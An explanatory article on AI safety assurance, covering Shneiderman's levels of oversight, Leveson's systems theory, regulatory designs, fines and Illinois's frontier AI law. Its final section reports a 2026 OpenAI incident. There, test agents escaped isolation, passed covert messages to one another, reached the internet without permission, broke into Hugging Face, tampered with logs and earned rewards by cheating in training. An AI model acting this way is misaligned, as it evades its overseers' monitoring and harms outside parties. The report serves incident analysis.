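# AI safety assurance in companies and across the industry, and how it relates to regulation

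## What are the levels of AI safety assurance, and where does government come in?

AI safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is as safe as its makers claim. The engineers who build a system log what it does and test it before release. Their company's managers decide whether a worrying test result delays a launch. Outsiders such as auditors, insurers, standards bodies and regulators do the rest. AI companies long did most of this work voluntarily or not at all. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of it by law, at least from the developers of the most capable models.

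The terms come from older industries, and lifts illustrate nearly all of them. A *standard* is a published specification that experts have agreed on, such as how fast the brake must grip if the car starts to fall. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it. In an external *audit*, someone from outside the company checks its work against stated criteria and reports a finding. A lift inspector, for example, goes through the brake tests and the maintenance log and writes down what does not match. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a model of lift, or the factory's way of managing quality, meets the standard. The usual reason to trust the certifier is *accreditation*, in which a recognised authority confirms that the certifier is competent. Assurance is whatever in this chain produces or checks evidence. *Regulation* means binding rules that a government makes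 and enforces, and it determines how much of that assurance is optional. A government can make the standard compulsory, or fine an owner who runs a lift without a valid certificate.

A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has no counterpart in the lift trade. US state laws apply the term to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

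### Fifteen recommendations at three levels

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) counts lifts among the mature technologies that users can recognise as reliable and safe. He argues that users could come to see AI systems the same way if technical practices made them reliable, management built a culture of safety, and independent oversight gave the public grounds for trust. He prefers the word "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

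By October of that year, the sketch had grown into fifteen recommendations. In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2020) groups them by who has to act.

| Level and aim | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Team: reliable systems | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Record what the system did, so that analysts can reconstruct a failure |
| | 2. Software engineering workflows | Adapt development routines to machine learning, including the collection and labelling of data |
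| | 3. Verification and validation testing | Try the system on benchmark tasks and with typical users |
| | 4. Bias testing | Look for training data and results that treat some groups unfairly |
| | 5. Explainable user interfaces | Let people understand a decision and challenge it |
| Organisation: safety culture | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | State the commitment often and deal openly with failures |
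| | 7. Hiring and training oriented to safety | Put safety into job descriptions and run exercises |
| | 8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses | Report harm, and also events that could have caused harm but did not |
| | 9. Internal review boards | Meet regularly on past problems and future plans |
| | 10. Alignment with industry standard practices | Take part in standards groups and adopt good practice |
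| Industry: trustworthy certification | 11. Government interventions and regulation | Set rules that protect the public without blocking innovation |
| | 12. External audits by accounting firms | Examine AI projects much as auditors examine company accounts |
| | 13. Insurance | Compensate for failures and set conditions for cover |
| | 14. Non-governmental and civil society organisations | Develop principles and press companies to improve |
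| | 15. Professional organisations and research institutes | Develop standards, policies and new ideas |

At the team level, the product is a reliable system, meaning one that does what its specification requires. A safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people put safety first when that means giving something up. Outsiders are involved partly because neither a team nor its employer can credibly vouch for itself.

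A team can test its own part of a self-driving car, but the finished car also depends on chips, training data, web services and maintenance from other firms, any of which may change from one day to the next. Research Features, a magazine that summarises academic work, reports that Shneiderman sees this as a reason for independent oversight of complete systems. It also reports that no industry is likely to adopt all fifteen recommendations, and that each still needs research to validate it. The list borrows from practices long used in aviation, hospitals and finance, but it does not include measurements of what they achieve in AI.

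### Government moves out of the industry level

Item 11 fits awkwardly in this scheme because it makes government one of five kinds of outside overseer, on a par with accountants and insurers. Shneiderman's February 2020 paper does the same. It lists regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alongside product certifiers, accounting firms and insurance companies, and includes only agencies that "regulate in ways that promote innovation".

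The book *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press published in January 2022, puts government in its own layer. A contents list dated January 2021 gives independent oversight one chapter and government regulation the next (Shneiderman, 2021, *Human-Centered AI*). The abstract of the book's *Introduction* (2022) names four levels: team, organisation, industry and government. Conference slides from June 2022 still list fifteen recommendations, but government has moved from item 11 to item 15 and is now the only item at the fourth level, which leaves four items for industry (Shneiderman, 2022, *Human-Centered AI*).

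The move matters because, if regulation is only one item among five, an industry with good auditors and willing insurers could plausibly say that it already has enough oversight. As a separate outer layer, regulation can apply to the auditors and insurers themselves. A legislature can make audits compulsory, decide who may perform them, or require companies to carry insurance. Shneiderman and colleagues proposed something like this for audits. According to *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, an article from UMIACS, a University of Maryland computing institute, they suggested annual audits modeled on financial audits, which courts and government agencies could then write into law.

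Still, Shneiderman gives the new government layer a modest role. A talk abstract by Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI*, lists four levels and then mentions government interventions "when needed". Some industry leaders fear that rules will slow them down, and Shneiderman replies that careful regulation sped up innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency. A review in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman* (2024), gives research funding as its example of what governments can do at their level. The role is probably modest partly because of when the book was written. According to a review on Ron Baecker's website, *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the book observes that governments had voiced plenty of concern about AI but enacted few laws.

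*Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a systematic literature review, also adds national and international levels to the team, organisation and industry levels. It found more proposals for companies than for governments, with nineteen at the organisation level, eight at the national level and two at the international level. Most of the advice to companies was incomplete, since only four of the nineteen proposals made clear both who should act and at what stage of development.

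### The older view: rules pass down, information passes up

Safety researchers had put government at the top of the structure decades earlier. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) drew on long study of hazardous industries by Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Its diagram runs from government down through regulators and associations, the company, its management and its staff to the hazardous process. Laws, regulations, company policy and work plans pass down, and people at each level interpret them for local conditions. Logs, incident reports, operations reviews and accident analyses pass up.

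The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), developed this into a general theory of accidents. In Leveson's terms each level imposes *constraints* on the one beneath it, such as "the power must never be on when the access door is open". To control anything, a person or a machine needs four things:

- a goal
- some means of acting on the process
- a model of how the process behaves
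- a way to find out what state it is in.

Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, or when feedback is wrong, late or absent. As Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators received a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the signal tracked the electrical power to the valve and not its position.

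Leveson puts legislatures at the top and regulatory agencies one level down, alongside industry associations, insurers and courts. Both of Shneiderman's arrangements are therefore partly right, because an agency that inspects companies works alongside private certifiers and insurers, while the legislature that created the agency stands above them all. Leveson also separates the control of development from the control of operation. At the FAA, for example, one group certifies aircraft designs and another supervises the airlines that fly them.

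The bigger disagreement with Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations is over whether meeting every level, with a reliable system, a safety culture and a certificate, is enough to ensure safety. Leveson argues that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and gives the case of a chemical reactor in England. Programmers had specified that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A signal of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer followed its specification and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have helped.

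Rasmussen adds that a structure that works today may not work in five years, because people under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the edge of safe practice. In a plant with several layers of protection, this drift is hard to notice because nothing visible happens when one layer fails. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to choices about ship design, harbour berths, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. Different people made these choices in different places, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how the choices fitted together. The problem is made worse because technology changes faster than management, and legislation changes more slowly still. US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write an adequate detailed rule.

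Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers' analyses of past accidents. These analyses are useful for learning how a flow of rules or information broke, but they cannot show how often an intact flow prevented a disaster, because nobody investigates when no accident happens.

### One practice followed upwards: recording failures

Recording failures appears at every level, and something different happens to the record at each.

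The team supplies the raw facts by keeping an audit trail. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, the audit trail preserves what the system did and in what order, so that engineers can later reconstruct a failure or near miss. If the team did not keep this record, nobody higher up can create it.

The company's role is to compare records across teams and give someone the authority to act on them. The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why this matters. Early tests had found that a catalyst did not react with the chemical ethylbenzene. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recounts that the catalyst's composition then changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion, but designers and operators at Moerdijk still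 believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. It is unclear from the accident report whether the news never entered the company's safety records, whether nobody at Moerdijk looked, or whether they looked and thought it did not apply to them. Any of these would be an organisational failure that better logging at the plant would not have fixed. Similarly, before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA had data on damage to the seals from earlier flights, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in the cold.

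Pooling records across an industry can reveal patterns that no single company has seen often enough to notice. The public AI Incident Database is an early example in AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that it has documented more than 1,000 cases, including self-driving vehicles that killed pedestrians and facial recognition errors that led to wrongful arrests. But near misses inside a company usually don't become public, so most of them are missing from a public database. Outside auditors can find more of them by asking to see the company's own log and checking whether it is complete.

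Government can require a company to report, investigate it without its consent, and then change the rules for every other company. How much this adds depends on what officials look at. By Leveson's account, Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk had limited resources and mostly confirmed that the company had the right documented procedures, with a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. They overlooked behaviour that they might have treated as violations. Leveson warns that assurance in general can also become a formality, because when a design is nearly finished and changes are expensive, there is strong pressure not to find serious problems. An official inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan similarly concluded that the safety work had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for ways in which it was unsafe.

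### Objections, and how far the replies go

Shneiderman reports an objection to each of the three original levels. At the team level, critics say that AI moves too fast for most software teams to adopt these practices. The reply is that audit trails take effort at the start but are worth it because they reduce injuries, damage and costs. That may well be true for society, and even for the company over several years. It is less obviously true for a team facing a deadline because, as Rasmussen's point about hidden drift suggests, a team that skips a safeguard usually sees no bad result.

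Sceptics say that short-term schedules, budgets and competition will make any company's commitment to safety small and brief. Shneiderman proposes annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and accepts that companies may need years to mature. Rasmussen would agree with the sceptics about the pressure. On this account, a campaign for safety culture works only while someone keeps pushing, because the pull towards cheaper and easier work never stops. Annual reports are a sensible way to keep pushing, but they depend on outsiders who read them and can act on a bad one.

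The remaining objection is that the outsiders may not be up to the job. Industry experts and leaders often dominate professional organisations, and they may push for weaker standards. To counter this, Shneiderman proposes wider participation and open reporting. Outside pressure has worked in at least one case, when the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years.

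Shipping is a less encouraging precedent. It has long had private overseers of the kind Shneiderman recommends: insurers, and classification societies that certify that ships meet technical standards. In Rasmussen's account of the run-up to a series of tanker and ferry accidents, shipowners influenced the classification societies, and together they did not keep legislators adequately informed. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition neutralised both the insurers and the national maritime administrations, so government oversight can be weakened by the same pressures as private oversight.

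## How can a law build on what companies already do?

AI companies already test their models, keep logs and write safety policies, so lawmakers can build on these practices. They can require companies to use a particular safeguard, reach a particular result, or run their own safety programme properly. These approaches leave different amounts of work to the company and fail in different ways.

### Rules about equipment, results and management

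Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they apply when a company makes plans, when it acts on them, or when it produces results that affect other people. Meat processing shows how a government can step in at each stage.

A *technology-based* rule applies when the company acts. For example, the government might order every plant to install a certain kind of refrigerator, and an inspector would only have to check that it is there. This works well if plants are alike and their methods change slowly, because one good solution will suit them all. Otherwise, some plants have to spend money for little benefit, and none has a reason to look for a better refrigerator.

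A *performance-based* rule sets a required result, such as a maximum level of Salmonella in meat, and lets each plant decide how to achieve it. This is usually cheaper than prescribing equipment, provided that officials can measure the result. They often can't measure Salmonella in time, because laboratories test only a few samples and perishable meat may have to leave the plant before the results come back. The risk of a chemical explosion is even harder to measure, because explosions are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

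*Management-based regulation* applies to a company's planning. The government requires the company to find its own hazards and to choose and run its own controls. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture introduced such a rule for meat and poultry, based on a system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A plant goes through its process step by step, lists what could contaminate the food, and picks the points at which it can control the danger. For each point, it sets a limit and decides how often to check it and what to do after a breach. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when companies differ too much for one technical rule and officials can't cheaply measure results.

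A law of this kind can require companies to make a plan, to carry it out, or both. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

Requiring companies to fix the dangers they find, but not to look for them, can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a safety study will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a danger to the public, which the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million. The study now loses the company $100,000 on average, even before counting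 the cost of the study itself, so the company is better off not looking. A law of this kind would discourage AI developers from testing in the same way. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems need both a duty to search and a duty to fix.

### When the company's own rules become law

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed that each company write its own rules, which would bind it like law once the government approved them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) develops the idea in detail. In its version, an agency sends back rules that are too weak, and public interest groups can comment on them. The company pays for its own compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough enough. If the company fails to enforce its rules, the government punishes the violation directly.

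The argument for this arrangement is that insiders can be much better inspectors than government officials. At one Australian drug factory, a team of three from the American parent company came twice a year without warning and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Insiders can also test staff secretly. A quality manager who suspected that laboratory staff were ignoring bad results slipped weak samples of the drug into their work to see whether they would report them. Government inspectors had no legal power to run such a test.

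Ayres and Braithwaite think the basic weakness of voluntary self-regulation is that a company able to find its problems may not want to fix them. They propose requiring the head of compliance to tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance group, and making it a crime not to report this.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state can punish a developer for breaching its own framework, but the paper describes no step at which an agency must approve the framework first. Developers therefore have some reason to promise little in it.

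### Disclosure and private checkers

Compulsory disclosure requires less of a company, which only has to publish certain facts. Sometimes the only purpose is to inform the public. When disclosure is meant to make managers notice and reduce the harm they cause, Coglianese and Lazer class it as a basic form of management-based regulation. Disclosure depends on readers who understand the information and can act on it, for instance by buying from another company.

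A government can also leave the checking to private auditors or certifiers. Massachusetts, for example, had state-authorised planners certify each company's plan for reducing toxic chemicals. Private checkers can specialise, and they help a government with a small budget oversee more companies. But they tend to be slightly more lenient than government inspectors would be, because the companies pay them. The regulator then has to find out both whether the company broke the rules and whether its auditor should have noticed.

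| Design | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes | When it suits | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | Government | Government inspectors | Government | Companies are alike and methods change slowly | A rule that a chatbot must give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to self-harm (hypothetical) |
| Required outcome | Government sets the result and the company picks the method | Government, by measuring the result | Government | Officials can measure results cheaply | A rule that AI-assisted car brakes must pass the usual braking test |
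| Management-based regulation | Government lists what a plan must cover and the company writes the plan | The company, then inspectors or auditors | Government | Companies differ and results are hard to measure | The EU AI Act's duty to run a risk management system for high-risk AI |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with government approval | The company's compliance group, which government inspectors audit | The company, or the government if the company fails to act | As above, for companies large enough to have a compliance group | A developer's safety framework that binds it once an agency has approved it (hypothetical) |
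| Compulsory disclosure | Government | Government checks that the report exists and is accurate, and readers judge the contents | Government for missing or false reports, customers and investors for bad news | Readers can understand the facts and act on them | Illinois's transparency report, due by the time a model is released |
| Private auditors and certifiers | Government or a standards body | The auditor or certifier | Government, though a certifier can also refuse its approval | Government lacks staff but can still check the checkers | Illinois's annual outside audit, from 2028 |

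Most laws mix these designs. The US meat rules combine HACCP plans with limits on Salmonella and E. coli, and the Illinois law combines a management duty with disclosure and audits.

### Why AI laws lean towards management

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is a clear example of a technology that is awkward to regulate. Instead of fixed safeguards, which like guardrails protect people without further attention, they favor oversight that works like a dog's leash, which allows exploration but only works if someone keeps hold of it. They want the law to require AI companies to provide that continuing oversight of their own systems.

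Their reasons resemble the conditions that Coglianese and Lazer set out two decades earlier. Developers know far more than officials about how their systems work and where they go wrong. A rule that officials write without this knowledge can easily fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent the developer from checking for discrimination.

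AI systems vary widely and change quickly. A cancer-screening tool and a self-driving car have little in common, and developers keep retraining both. A general-purpose chatbot has so many uses that no regulator could list all its harmful outputs, let alone measure them. Performance tests still make sense for products with a narrow function, such as brakes.

The European Union's AI Act reflects this reasoning. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, but for high-risk systems it mainly requires a "continuous iterative process" of finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, also called for risk management.

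Coglianese and Crum suggest that such a duty might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. It is plausible, though impossible to know, that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan would have asked for more testing in the dark.

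The case for management rules is strongest for AI as a whole. Common technical rules are more plausible for frontier developers, who are a much smaller group and more alike than a hospital and a carmaker are. But their methods change quickly, so a rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that if officials don't know enough to prescribe a technology or measure a result, they may not know enough to recognise good management either.

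### What a fine can and cannot buy

All of these designs depend on companies having a reason to comply. Economists often start from a simple model in which a company compares the cost of complying with the fine it can expect. Fines alone will induce it to comply only if

*cost of compliance < probability of detection × fine*

In Illinois, the maximum civil penalty for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, is $1 million the first time they break the law and $3 million each time after that. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example assumes that a safety duty costs $2 million to meet and that courts always impose the maximum penalty. It also assumes that the attorney general has a 20% chance of discovering and punishing a breach without an audit, and a 90% chance with an outside audit.

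| Expected fine | Without an audit (20%) | With an audit (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| First violation ($1 million) | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Later violation ($3 million) | $600,000 | $2.7 million |

Only the last figure is higher than the $2 million cost of complying. A company that cared only about fines would break the rule the first time, with or without an audit, and would comply afterwards only if it was audited. Audits make more difference when the duty is cheaper. If complying cost $500,000, an audit alone would be enough to raise the expected fine for a first violation above that cost.

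Audits cannot raise the cap on fines, so even if they caught every first violation, the $1 million fine would not justify spending more than $1 million to avoid one. That is little money for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a safety test that delayed a product and lost the company one day's revenue would cost more than the fine. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine would be 0.005% of annual revenue.

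A 90% chance of detection isn't guaranteed either. An auditor has to find the breach in whatever records the company keeps and report it even though the company is its client, and the attorney general then has to act on it. The duty to have an audit is easier to enforce, because the developer must send the report to the state and officials will notice if it doesn't arrive. But if the audit cost more than $1 million, the developer would spend less by skipping it and paying the first fine.

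Stricter rules can make matters worse when the penalty stays the same. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that raising a standard improves conduct at the companies that still comply but leads others to break the rule and risk the fine. Past a certain point, the loss in compliance outweighs the improvement.

Companies care about more than fines. They worry about lawsuits and losing customers, some of their managers want to do the right thing, and a safety measure may pay for itself. Illinois makes developers publish a redacted copy of each audit report, and a bad report could cost a company much more than $1 million in lost business. The calculation covers only the fine, which by itself probably gives the largest developers little incentive to comply.

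### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite warn against relying on a single huge penalty, which is a reason for caution about the obvious answer of raising the maximum fine. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever punish anyone, because the penalty is far too severe for ordinary offences. The stations know this and can ignore its threats. An agency that could only ban an AI model used by millions of people would have the same problem.

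Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* proposes an *enforcement pyramid*, a series of responses that become harsher and rarer towards the top. The agency starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes. At the top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The agency moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates, a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. Under a flat penalty, a company can save money by negotiating for months before it complies. The pyramid removes this advantage because delay brings a harsher response.

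A second pyramid applies to the whole industry. The government begins by letting companies regulate themselves. If they abuse this freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, and then to detailed commands with penalties. This gives the industry association a reason to discipline its worst members, since stricter regulation would burden every company.

According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the more severe the sanctions an agency can escalate to, the more often it can get its way by persuasion. Consistent with this, a study of 96 Australian agencies found that some of the most powerful regulators, including a central bank that could take over other banks, almost never used their strongest powers. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so it shows that some agencies combine strong powers with persuasion, but not whether the combination works.

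By this standard, the Illinois pyramid is short. Levi and colleagues describe civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation and mention no power to suspend a developer's work. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that when the top of the pyramid is low, a bold enough company may find offences that are worth more than any penalty the agency can impose.

### Paperwork without change

The main objection to building on companies' own systems is that companies may produce the documents without changing what they do. Krawiec raised this objection in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, shortly after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. US law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. But the outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works. A company can therefore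 get a lighter penalty by having a code of conduct and a training course, while honest companies have to pay for the same things to protect themselves.

Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct. In interviews at four large Canadian companies, 57 employees could not name specific occasions when an ethics code had changed their behaviour. Only three large studies had tested the kind of programme that US sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred lawbreaking. In the most recent study, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated workplace safety violations. The researchers suspected that managers were using the programmes as cover. It is also possible that companies adopted the programmes because they had bad records.

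Krawiec mainly criticises laws that reward a company for having a programme, and does not claim that every form of shared regulation must fail. Illinois differs by making the programme compulsory and requiring an audit, but a developer can still write an impressive framework that changes nothing. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies will "go through the motions" if nobody checks. Like Ayres and Braithwaite, they argue that the government must inspect what companies do and punish them more severely if they persist.

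Evidence from food safety partly supports this reply. When US officials examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet since the rules came in, Salmonella had fallen by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. The effect of Massachusetts's planning law was hard to judge for a similar reason, because toxic emissions also fell faster than average in neighbouring states without such a law. Coglianese and Crum cite later research by Bennear (2007) that did link state planning laws to lower toxic pollution. On balance, management rules seem able to reduce harm even when companies follow them badly, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

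The meat inspectors' difficulties also show what a government needs in order to judge companies' own safety plans. Inspectors were in the plants all the time, but they had trained to look at and smell carcasses. They could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI agency would need people who can tell a thorough risk analysis from a thin one, and such people are expensive to hire. Illinois can pay for some of this because its emergency management agency may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

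## How is an AI failure analysed, and what must the project have recorded?

An official can learn a lot about the quality of a developer's safety plan from the times it failed. A *post-incident analysis* is a structured inquiry into how a failure happened and what has to change. It depends on records the team made before anyone knew there would be an inquiry.

The best-documented case in AI so far happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

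### The records a team needs

Investigators mostly rely on five kinds of record. The European Union's AI Act requires versions of all five for *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the system did | What happened, and in what order | Systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12) |
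| Versions of the model, data and settings | Whether the system that failed is the one that passed the tests | Documentation must cover versions, later changes and where the data came from (Article 11 and Annex IV) |
| Test results | What the team knew before release | Test reports must carry a date and the signature of the person responsible (Annex IV) |
| Approvals | Who accepted a risk, and on what information | The maker must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff (Article 17) |
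| Known problems | Whether anyone had seen the fault before | Documentation must list the system's limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes (Annex IV) |

The maker must write the technical documentation before selling the system and keep it for ten years afterwards. Makers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Some harms take longer than that to come to light. If a rejected job applicant found evidence of discrimination a year later, investigators could still read how the maker had tested the system, but the record of how it handled that application might be gone.

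For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 53 requires developers to document training, testing and evaluation results, but the Act has no matching rule about logs. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the logging duty would probably not have applied to it.

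Even when logs exist, they can be hard to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the incident from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that each transcript had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

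METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show something other than the command it ran. These were small, obvious experiments, and METR saw no agent succeed in erasing its earlier actions. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but OpenAI does not make clear whether they are. In any case, a team that tests capable agents should store its logs where the agents can't reach them.

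### Preserving evidence and building a timeline

An analysis usually goes through six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before repairs destroy it.
2. Build a timeline of what happened and who knew about it.
3. Find the contributing causes at each level, from the software up to management and outside bodies.
4. Assign corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline.
5. Check that the actions worked.
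6. Share the lessons with others who run similar systems.

The first step often conflicts with getting things running again. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and preserved its storage. It then started a fresh copy without the messages that agents had been leaving for one another on the old one. METR later saw only one transcript from before this rebuild. After the break-in came to light, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. This kept the model safe, but METR could not question it or rerun the test to see whether it would behave the same way again.

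Some of the evidence from the main period is missing too. METR estimates its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why OpenAI did not preserve the rest. According to METR, resets of the test computers wiped some of the missing material, and an unknown share of the transcripts stopped early.

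A good timeline records what happened separately from what people knew at the time, because early signs all look obvious in hindsight. This timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to a shared internal service | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 12 May | Left a first message there for other agents | No sign that anyone noticed |
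| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Security staff found that someone had gained administrator control |
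| 6–7 July | Tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | No sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
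| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and connect them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI and Hugging Face needed both companies' records to trace a breach at Hugging Face to an OpenAI model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had kept poor logs, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link its model to the breach.

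### Five whys, and a systems analysis

The simplest way to look for causes is to keep asking why. Toyota made this method, the *five whys*, famous as a way of tracing a factory fault to its origin. Applied to OpenAI's slow response, it might go like this:

1. Why didn't OpenAI stop the break-in? Nobody there knew about it.
2. Why did nobody know? OpenAI was not running a monitor that would have read these agents' reasoning and raised the alarm.
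3. Why not? It had concentrated that kind of monitoring on internal coding work.
4. Why were research tests a lower priority? Staff presumably thought that isolation made them safe.
5. Why did they think so? They had probably designed the isolation with weaker models in mind.

The first three answers come from OpenAI's report and the last two are guesses. Together they suggest a sensible fix, which is to monitor research tests as well. But the chain leaves out 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and the test carried on anyway. An analyst who began with "Why did the agents try to cheat?" would have arrived at a different cause, the way OpenAI trains its models. The method follows one line of causes, and the result depends heavily on the first question and on where the analyst stops.

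Leveson's alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method for finding the missing constraints and faulty feedback behind a particular accident. The analyst first collects the facts and draws a diagram of who was supposed to control what. For each person or group in the diagram, the analyst asks what they were responsible for, what they did, what they believed at the time, and why their decision seemed reasonable to them. The analyst then looks for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual change in habits, before recommending anything.

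A short version for the OpenAI incident would cover at least five parts of the structure.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Such cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also given some agents a far higher limit on reasoning than its customers get, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to break the rules.

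On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but they still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The test was supposed to make models hack, so strange network activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

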